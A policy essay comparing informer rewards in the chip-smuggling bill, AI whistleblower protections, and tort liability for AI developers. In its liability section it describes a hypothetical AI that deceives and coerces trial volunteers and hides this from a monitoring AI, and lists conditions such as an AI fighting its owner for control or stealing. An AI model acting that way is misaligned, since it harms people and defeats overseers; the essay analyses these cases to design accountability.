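The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) sets the award at 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected, with no minimum fine. The $1 million threshold that IAPS describes appears in the House bill of the same name, which members introduced in late 2025 and a committee later amended. The two bills differ on several other points that matter to an informer.

| | Senate, as passed | House, as introduced |
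|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Duty to pay an award | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| First update to the informer | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
| Later updates | At least every 90 days | At least every 180 days |
| Money the fund keeps at year end | Estimated outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

People who are not US citizens can claim rewards, which is essential because most violations happen abroad. Informers must volunteer the information and submit it under penalty of perjury, but they can stay anonymous until they collect the reward. The Senate text excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on any of three government blacklists. Employees of a blacklisted company can still claim unless they are personally listed.

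Compliance officers, internal auditors and some outside accountants normally can't claim a reward for what they learn in those jobs, and nobody can normally claim one for information obtained through a crime. Neither restriction applies if the informer told a supervisor or senior compliance official at least 120 days earlier, or had good reason to think the company was obstructing an investigation. The restrictions also don't apply if reporting seemed necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", which is an odd test for a national security law. IAPS thinks these exceptions may be too broad for criminally obtained information. As the bill is written, an employee who illegally copied files could tell his supervisor, wait four months and claim a reward.

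BIS would have 120 days from enactment to open the programme and a secure reporting website. It would then have 60 days to decide whether each report was credible and, if so, to begin a formal investigation. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), the bill as introduced, would have given BIS 180 days to finish all but the most complex investigations. The version that passed requires only that BIS finish them in "a reasonable amount of time", and it sets no deadline for paying the award. The loss of the 180-day limit is significant because long waits already weaken the SEC programme.

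Anyone who suffers retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The Senate text lists reporting to an employer among the protected acts, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Secretary. An employee who told only her manager might therefore be unprotected, as she would be under Dodd-Frank. The House version expressly covers such an employee and forbids employers from impeding reports to the Commerce Department.

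The rewards have a similar gap. The bill's stated purpose includes rewarding reports that lead the government to seize smuggled goods, but the bill calculates awards only from fines. A warehouse worker whose tip led to the seizure of a $100 million shipment would receive nothing unless a fine followed.

### Still waiting for the House

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its amended version 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to the wtfvote.us page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 20 May. The full House does not appear to have voted on either. wtfvote.us lists the Senate bill's last action as "Held at the desk", meaning the House received it but did not refer it to a committee.

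Another route is the annual defence authorization bill, which attracts other measures because Congress has passed it every year for decades. In November 2026, lawmakers were pressing to add three other chip bills to it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or a similar safeguard for exported chips, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. In early December, congressional leaders approved all three for the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

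Neither article mentions the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, so it is probably not in the defence bill, though Congress had not yet released the final text. If the chips bill has not become law by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Meanwhile, some informers could use a Treasury programme that rewards reports of money laundering and sanctions violations. IAPS says BIS has encouraged people to report to the programme. But a civil fine from BIS does not by itself qualify an informer for an award, and many export violations have no clear link to laundering or sanctions.

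### Whether it would pay for itself

IAPS expects the programme to bring in more than it costs. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and journalists have reported several smuggling cases worth more than $100 million each. The maximum fine in any one of these cases would have exceeded BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million. IAPS also argues that BIS already collects enough in penalties to start the programme. Since fiscal 2011, annual export penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million.

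The second argument doesn't fit the Senate text. The bill would create a fund to pay for awards and running costs, but the fund would receive only fines from cases that began with or depended on an informer's report. Most of the existing $29 million would therefore still go elsewhere. The bill would make BIS cover the early costs from its ordinary budget. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), correctly says the bill appropriates no new funds, but BIS would have to take the start-up money from other work.

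If the programme cost $10 million a year to run and awards averaged 20 per cent of fines, it would break even with $12.5 million a year in fines that BIS would not otherwise have collected. That is 43 per cent of the total in a median year. A single $200 million fine, paid in full, would leave $160 million after the award, enough to run the programme for 16 years.

But the fund could not save that money, because under the Senate text whatever is left at the end of each year goes to the Treasury, apart from the estimated cost of outstanding awards. The government could make a large profit in one year and the programme could still run short of money in the next. The $100 million reserve in the House version would prevent this.

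Only additional fines count towards the profit. If BIS would have caught the violator anyway, paying an informer just reduces what the Treasury receives. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the Chip Security Act to lead to penalties for very few more people and to reduce the deficit by less than $500,000 (CBO, 2026). That act does not pay informers, so the estimate is only weak evidence about this bill.

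IAPS is probably right that the programme would pay for itself over a decade, because one large fine would cover so much of the cost. It is much less certain that fines would cover the cost in any particular year, and a programme that deterred all smuggling would collect no fines.

Relying on fines can also distort enforcement. The Senate text lets BIS spend money from the fund on general enforcement once it has paid all outstanding awards, so the bureau would gain from imposing larger fines. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core functions, which is close to Hanson's proposal to separate the officials who set fines from those who spend the money.

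### Compared with a fine-insured bounty

| | Fine-insured bounty | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The bounty hunter | BIS |
| Size of the fine | Harm divided by the chance of detection, plus enforcement costs | Up to twice the value of the transaction |
| Informer's payment | A bounty, in Hanson's version well below the fine | 10 to 30 per cent of what BIS collects |
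| Who guarantees the fine | An insurer | Nobody |

An informer under the bill depends on BIS at every stage. The 60-day deadline makes a report harder to ignore, but the informer has no remedy if BIS misses it, and she can't take the case to court herself. Grunewald suggests that Congress could authorise *qui tam* suits against export violators, possibly alongside the reward programme. That would give informers some of the independence that Hanson wants for bounty hunters, but they would face the same constitutional problems that relators face now.

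Giving the informer only a minority share of the fine has the same effects as Hanson's gap between fine and bounty. It discourages smugglers from reporting themselves through a friend, since they would still lose at least 70 per cent of the fine. But it also allows smugglers to outbid the reward with hush money. On a $200 million fine, the informer would receive at most $60 million, so any payment for silence between $60 million and $200 million would leave both better off.

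The lack of an insurer is the most serious difference. Suppose a reseller expects a $30 million profit from smuggling a $100 million shipment. By Becker's condition, a $200 million fine deters the reseller if the chance of paying it is above 15 per cent. But suppose the reseller is a shell company in Malaysia with $1 million in the bank, whose owners withdraw the profit as soon as it arrives. The company is judgment-proof, so it would lose only $1 million even if it were certain to be convicted. The informer would receive at most $300,000, or nothing if the owners emptied the account first.

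IAPS accepts that small foreign resellers are common in chip smuggling and that BIS may struggle to collect from them, but argues that many of the other companies involved are large and are based or do substantial business in the United States. Server builders and TSMC fit this description. The reward would therefore work best against large companies that sold chips carelessly, and less well against the people who set up the shell companies.

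Under a fine-insured bounty, the reseller would need an insurer able to pay the full $200 million, and that insurer would want to know where the chips were going before covering the sale. Congress could adopt only this part of the scheme by barring exporters from shipping controlled chips to buyers without this insurance. Honest small resellers would then have to buy it too, and some might not find an insurer.

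### Why chips are easier than safety

The export rule is fairly clear. A controlled chip needs a licence before it goes to China. BIS has records of the licences it has granted, so an official can often check the central claim in a tip against them, although it is harder to prove what the seller knew.

The evidence also lasts, because a chip stays in a server long after the sale and someone can still take it apart to find out who made it. Three smuggling cases reported in 2024 involved nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips worth about $230 million, and the evidence came from procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with smugglers.

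Many people handle a smuggled chip, including server builders, distributors, freight forwarders, resellers and data centre staff. They work for different companies in different countries, so they are less likely than colleagues at an AI laboratory to stay silent out of shared loyalty. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over AI servers worth $390 million after an anonymous tip. IAPS takes this as a sign that insiders are willing to come forward, though the case also suggests that some will do so without an American reward.

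A duty to develop AI safely has few of these advantages. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a separate bill that offers protection but no reward. It covers reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Suppose a company's tests show that its model can help with cyberattacks, and the company adds a filter that stops most harmful requests. Competent engineers could disagree about whether that response was appropriate. An official could not settle the question in 60 days from a shipping record, and might have to repeat the tests with the company's cooperation.

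That ambiguity is tolerable in a law that only protects people's jobs, because an employee can deserve protection for an honest report that turns out to be wrong. It is much harder to base a $200 million fine on something so ambiguous. Safety failures also have no sale price from which to calculate the fine.

Companies can lawfully get around even clear export rules. A Chinese company, for example, can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing a chip. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against this, and a Commerce Department rule began to address it in November 2026. Export rules also don't prevent a developer from training a dangerous model on chips it lawfully owns.

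A legislature could make some safety duties more like the chip rule, for example by requiring developers to file the results of a specified test before release. An employee could then prove that her company had filed nothing, or that the filed results differed from those in its logs. But if the test missed the danger, a company could pass it, file honest results and release the model, and an informer would have no violation to report.

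## Protection without payment: the laws for AI whistleblowers

A legislature can protect someone who honestly reports a danger, even though a duty to develop AI safely may be too vague to support a $200 million fine. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has protected some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, since January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill, would protect AI workers nationwide. The European Union has a reporting channel for AI, backed by its general whistleblower law, but like the two American measures, it does not pay people for reports.

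### What an insider can lose

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. But most American employers can still ask for broad confidentiality agreements, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, and even an unenforceable agreement can frighten people into silence.

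Equity that an employee hasn't yet earned is easier to take away. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), puts the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. If these self-reported figures are right, an engineer dismissed with two years of equity still to earn would lose roughly $490,000 to $635,000, as well as her salary.

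Many people in the industry are not US citizens and can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. An engineer on the usual skilled-worker visa has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, but a retaliation case can take years, so she might have to pursue it from abroad. Ganz and Koch recommend letting her stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what she reported happened.

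The damage to her career is harder to quantify. There are only a few frontier developers, and a competitor may be just as wary of hiring an informer. Her spouse may also work in the industry, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes is common around San Francisco.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

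### Three regimes

| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, but only risk staff for dangers that break no law | Current and former employees, and probably contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants, helpers and relatives |
| What they may report | Violations and catastrophic risks | Violations, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
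| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Congress, federal agencies, managers | Employer, national authorities, the AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders, legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Employer must justify its action once the employee shows | That the report contributed to it | Apparently the same | That she reported and then suffered harm |
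| Reward | None | None | None |

California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for reporting catastrophic risks that involve no violation, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A court could read that phrase to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An engineer whose role is borderline might not learn whether she is covered until she has lost her job and sued.

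An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final version covers only employees. This is a serious gap because, as LawAI notes, developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legal 500 reads the federal bill as covering independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues describe the inclusion of contractors as an improvement in a later version. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive clearly covers independent contractors.

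SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It has extra rules for large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since then because computing budgets have grown.

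### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

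An accident that an engineer expects to kill 40 people is therefore below the threshold, and so are separate incidents that the engineer expects to kill hundreds in total. LawAI gives the example of a model that can coach someone through building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The death toll could be high enough, but explosives aren't on the list, so SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported the danger.

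The federal bill uses a broader test. It would protect a report that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. The explosives example could well qualify. Federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal AI technology. Bullock and Arnold expect that it wouldn't protect highly speculative fears. Someone who worries that a future model might deceive its developers would probably need a test result or similarly concrete evidence.

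Some states already protect employees in every industry who report dangers. New York's general whistleblower law applies even when the danger is to one person, and Illinois's protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, does not appear to add a protection or reward of its own, but employees there can still rely on the general law. Illinois's general law would likewise apply alongside SB 315, the state's AI legislation.

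The EU Directive protects reports of breaches, including reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. Failing to deal with a serious danger may itself be a breach, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A European engineer may therefore be able to report much of what the American bill would cover, if she can connect the danger to one of these duties.

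### Whom to tell

A frontier developer in California may not prevent or punish reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. It's unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The federal bill would settle that, since Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress among those a worker could warn.

Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the informer every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director she has accused. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but SB 53 protects her against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. She may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identifies her and retaliates. LawAI thinks companies will often be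 able to identify informers, particularly if only a few people have access to the information.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, whereas SB 53 sets no deadline for California's Attorney General. Ganz and Koch, who both advised the AI Office on its channel, say that potential informers stay silent mainly because they expect nobody to act.

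The Directive also protects people who go public, for example when the public is in imminent danger or when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. Neither American regime does this. Ganz and Koch consider such protection unprecedented in the United States and don't recommend adding it there.

An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, because many American developers sell their models in Europe. But she would struggle to use a European employment law against a Californian employer, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the people she may tell. So the regulator with the strongest powers over her employer may be one she can't safely contact.

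There is little evidence on whether people use these channels. The AI Office does not appear to have published any figures on reports. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised figures on employee reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may see only the annual figures.

### After the dismissal

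Suppose an engineer reports a danger in March and her company dismisses her in April, citing poor performance. Under SB 53, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The federal bill appears to use the same test. Under the Directive, she only has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, and the employer must then justify the dismissal.

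Ganz and Koch would go further than SB 53 and presume retaliation when a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California already does in some other cases. That would help an engineer dismissed soon after reporting, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

SB 53 lets a court order a company to suspend a whistleblower's dismissal while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't pause the order. The court must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues. Suspending the dismissal may be the most valuable remedy for someone on a visa, because money that arrives three years later wouldn't let them stay in the country.

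California's own penalty is weak, since its Labor Commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The threat of a lawsuit deters more. The federal bill would require double back pay, but the amount depends on whether equity counts as pay. If the Anthropic engineer were out of work for two years and lost $1.1 million, double back pay would be about $2.2 million with equity included. With salary alone, it would be between $960,000 and $1.25 million, roughly what she had lost. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably allow claims for equity, but they want the law to include equity explicitly.

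### The federal bill's remaining chances

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Like the chip bill, it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless it passes first.

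*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That needn't hurt the bill, since several of its original sponsors are Democrats. The industry hasn't opposed it strongly. Bullock and Arnold attribute this partly to the fact that the bill would only require companies not to punish whistleblowers.

### Dangers that break no law

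If a company broke no law, neither the SEC programme nor the chip bill could pay an award, because their awards come from penalties. A fine-insured bounty could not pay either, however large the harm, because the hunter would have no violation to prove.

Suppose a company's tests show that users can get a model to give extremely effective help with making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no law forbids the release, no reward is available. But a covered employee in California can still report the danger. If the company dismisses her for it, the court has to decide whether she had reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not whether the release was illegal. That question is much easier to answer, which is why protection can extend to risks that legislators have not yet thought to prohibit.

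Laws that protect whistleblowers don't require anyone to act on their reports. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change what they do. So an official may agree with the engineer's warning but have no way to stop the release.

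A legislature can narrow the gap by turning more dangers into violations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that helps with biological weapons, releasing one is a violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Rewarding people who report breaches would give companies another reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

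### What a share of the penalty could pay

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than seven months' pay for the Anthropic engineer. To recover the $1.1 million she loses in two years out of work, even at 30 per cent, she would need the state to collect the maximum penalty for four separate violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a year of ignoring a framework is one violation or many.

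If a reward program copied the SEC's $1 million threshold, no single SB 53 penalty would qualify, because none can exceed that amount. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so someone who exposed a smaller company with a frontier model would receive nothing.

The AI Act could support much larger rewards. It allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a whistleblower who received 10 per cent of that maximum would get €30 million. The EU's penalties could fund a reward programme, but the EU has not created one. California would have to raise its penalties before it could fund one.

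A government could instead pay a fixed sum from public funds for a report that an expert panel confirmed, even if nobody had broken a law. But every powerful model has some dangerous capability, so the panel would have to judge whether the company's response was good enough. A similar judgement makes it hard to enforce a safety duty with a fine, although a mistaken award of $1 million does less damage than a mistaken penalty of $200 million.

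### The case for adding rewards

Even a good protection law leaves the informer with some of the risk. If the engineer loses $1.1 million by reporting and has a 60 per cent chance of winning it back in court, she loses about $440,000 on average. If the law awards double back pay, including equity, she breaks even with a 50 per cent chance of winning, before counting legal costs and stress. She would still have to sue, and many people with a good case don't want to spend years on a lawsuit. A reward would also help someone whose losses are impossible to prove, such as a job offer that never came.

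Ganz and Koch describe whistleblower protections as extremely effective, arguing that they uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. These figures show that informers matter, but not that protection persuaded them to come forward. There is better evidence from American fraud suits, where larger expected payments brought in more cases without an obvious fall in quality.

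The guide nevertheless recommends no payment for reporting. It recommends fines for retaliation that rise with a company's revenue and ideally go to the worker. If the fine were 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with $5 billion in revenue would owe $5 million, a large sum even for an AI engineer. But she would receive it only if her employer retaliated and lost the case, so the fine mainly improves protection against retaliation.

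### The case against

An employee who risks her career to report something without a reward probably believes it. Payment makes that less likely, as the 12,000 tips the SEC received from two people suggest. Ganz and Koch consider technical expertise essential for an agency that receives unpaid reports, and paid reports would probably require more of it.

A more difficult problem is that rewards could damage trust inside safety teams. Their members are supposed to look for, record and debate possible failures, often before anyone knows whether they are real. If a colleague could earn millions by forwarding a worrying memo, people might write fewer memos, and managers might keep the team away from sensitive projects. Protection alone has some of this effect too, but an informer who expects to lose money has little reason to search for incriminating documents. Nobody seems to have measured how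 rewards would affect safety teams.

The chip bill normally denies rewards to compliance officers and auditors. Their equivalents in an AI company are the safety staff, who are almost exactly the group that SB 53 protects when they report a danger that breaks no law. Denying them rewards would preserve some trust but exclude the people who know most. The bill makes an exception for those who wait 120 days, but that would be too slow for a model due for release next week.

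Rewards also encourage people to copy evidence, which in an AI case may be valuable or dangerous. LawAI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law could let competitors obtain trade secrets by hiring people who know them, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Limiting protection, and any reward, to reports made through a secure government channel would address most of these risks.

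Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who hands over test results showing a danger that breaks no law may not be covered. SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her for the report, but she could still be sued over the documents under federal trade secret law. Ganz and Koch recommend extending immunity to every protected disclosure, which would cost the government nothing and would probably matter more to her than a $300,000 reward.

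## Liability for developers and damages for near misses

If a developer releases a dangerous model without breaking any law, there is no penalty from which to pay an informer. But if the model injures someone, that person can sue under tort law, the branch of civil law that covers wrongs other than broken contracts. The suit doesn't require a statute that prohibits what the developer did, and no employee has to risk her job to start it.

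The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that such lawsuits should be the main way of governing AI. He argues that developers take too many risks because other people would suffer most of the harm, and that the natural remedy is to make developers pay for it. A tax on risk would serve the same purpose, but nobody can yet measure how much danger a particular model adds, whereas it is usually easier to tell which system caused an accident after it happens.

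### Why ordinary liability falls short

Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. This is hard when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system, as Weil told Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

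The inquiry is also narrow. A court might find a developer careless for skipping a test that its competitors run, but is unlikely to decide that the developer should never have built the model.

Under product liability, a seller can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. But a plaintiff who alleges a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which raises the same difficulty. Product liability also would not normally apply to a system that a developer built only for its own use.

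A developer also can't pay for the worst harms. Weil puts the largest insurance policies now available at about $10 billion, enough to cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A model that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, and even a developer that raised $100 billion could pay for only 1 per cent of it. Damages couldn't be collected at all after human extinction, because no one would be alive to sue.

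Weil gives the example of a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its average gain is $50 billion. The method Extinction Bounties used for a risk of this size gives an average harm of $82 billion, but the company would bear almost none of it.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil would apply strict liability to training and deploying AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control. He thinks American courts could add advanced AI to the activities they already treat as abnormally dangerous without departing far from precedent, though he doesn't expect them to do so soon.

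Strict liability alone does not address harms too large for a developer to pay for. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked, since nobody could collect the damages if it happened.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, including a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is

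0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each plaintiff therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, and the company pays $2.01 billion instead of $10 million.

The trial counts as a near miss because the system revealed its deceptiveness over something fairly small. Perhaps it had narrow goals, or didn't understand its situation well enough to wait for a better opportunity. The company could not have relied on that beforehand, since it presumably wouldn't have deployed the system without thinking it was honest.

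### How a court would calculate the award

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for each plaintiff's award. With slightly different letters from his, it is

punitive damages = U × (C/T) × (e/a).

U is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, C is the plaintiff's own loss, and T is the total expected harm that the developer can pay for. The last two terms are elasticities, which measure how far the precautions that prevent an injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The elasticity for this plaintiff's injury is e, and the average for all the injuries is a. If precautions halve the injury, the elasticity is 1 if they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 if they cut it by only 10 per cent.

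In the drug trial, every injury has the same cause, so e/a is 1 and each of the 100 plaintiffs gets $20 million of the $2 billion. Suppose instead that the system deceived only 50 of the volunteers, and an ordinary arithmetic error in their doses harmed the other 50. If the elasticities are 1 for deception and 0.2 for the error, the average is 0.6. Each deceived volunteer then gets about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million, although their injuries are equally bad. The total is still $2 billion, but the company has much more reason to work on preventing deception than arithmetic errors.

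Juries already estimate C in ordinary cases. Weil thinks T is manageable too, because the company will probably withdraw a system that fails like this, so only the harm it has already done needs to be added up. U and the elasticities are much harder to estimate. He suggests that specialists list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe too large for the damages to be paid, and test each one. Some tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing the catastrophe that way, and others the chance that it would have done so if it were capable.

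For example, suppose the tests indicate a 2 per cent chance that the system could have disabled a national power grid, and a 10 per cent chance that it would have done so if able. If the harm would have been $1 trillion, this possibility adds 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $2 billion to U. The sum over the listed possibilities is a minimum, since the specialists will have missed some. The jury could also consider more general warning signs, such as whether the system resists being shut down.

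The estimate has to describe the risk at the time of deployment. By the trial, the company has withdrawn the system, so it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but everyone also knows that it deceived people. Weil wants the jury to use the estimate a reasonable person would have made with the information the company had or should have had. The accident can guide the specialists' choice of tests and may show what the company should have known.

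Experts would still disagree widely. If the company's expert put the risk at 0.0002 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, U would fall from $2 billion to $2 million. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction, because a company deciding what to build responds to the award it expects on average. He adds that a regulator would have to make the same estimate earlier, without the information provided by the system's failure.

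He is right about the regulator, but the hope that errors will cancel out is more doubtful. Jurors who have just heard 100 injured people testify may find a catastrophe easier to imagine than the company reasonably did. But the company knows its system better than the plaintiffs' experts do and can afford to hire more experts. No court appears to have tried such a calculation, so nobody knows which bias would be stronger.

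American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. They also distrust awards that are many times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but courts have not adopted their approach.

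Weil thinks legislation is the more realistic route. A state could drop the malice requirement for AI cases, although the constitutional question would remain. A statute would also give developers notice of the rule before the first accident, which a court cannot do.

### Foom liability

Robin Hanson had already proposed a rule that would be easier for a jury to apply. His *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system working to improve itself finds a huge secret advance, quickly becomes far more capable and ends up acting on values its builders never intended. Hanson worries less about this than many people, but he wants a policy that would help a lot if the danger is high and do little harm if it is low.

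The scenario requires many specific things to go wrong. Hanson infers that for every complete version there are probably many partial ones, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Developers who pay heavily for the partial versions, and more for those that come closer, will also work to prevent the complete one. He proposes strict liability, compulsory cover for those who might not be able to pay, and damages of

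D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. The legislature would choose both. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
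- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose the harm is $10 million, M is $1 million and F is 2. If four conditions contributed, the damages are

($1 million + $10 million) × 2^4 = $11 million × 16 = $176 million.

With none of the conditions, the developer would owe $11 million. With all eight, it would owe about $2.8 billion.

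M matters most when a very alarming event does little damage. If a system met all eight conditions but stole only $10,000, the damages would be about $259 million with an M of $1 million and about $2.6 million without M.

In Weil's drug trial, the system was an agent and deceived people, and its owner probably monitored it badly. If it could also do a wide range of tasks, N is 4 and the company owes $176 million, less than a tenth of what it owes under Weil's method. F would have to be about 3.7 to produce the same total as Weil's method. Hanson leaves M and F open so that people who accept the general policy can argue about the numbers, but once chosen, the same two numbers would apply to every case.

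Weil objects that the formula looks arbitrary. All the conditions count equally, though a system that fights its owner for control seems much more worrying than one that can do many tasks. The conditions are also matters of degree, so the jury would keep much of the discretion that Hanson wants to remove. In the drug trial, the jury would halve the damages to $88 million if it decided that the range of tasks was not wide.

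One advantage of the list is that engineers can read it before they build anything. They can tell that better monitoring would reduce their employer's liability without estimating the chance of catastrophe. Weil accepts the value of a simple rule, and would welcome one that approximated his formula with inputs a jury could estimate more easily.

### Who should receive the money

Both methods can give victims far more than they lost. Someone who could receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury might not try very hard to avoid the injury, and might even help cause it. Hanson added in 2024 that much of the money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislation could divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

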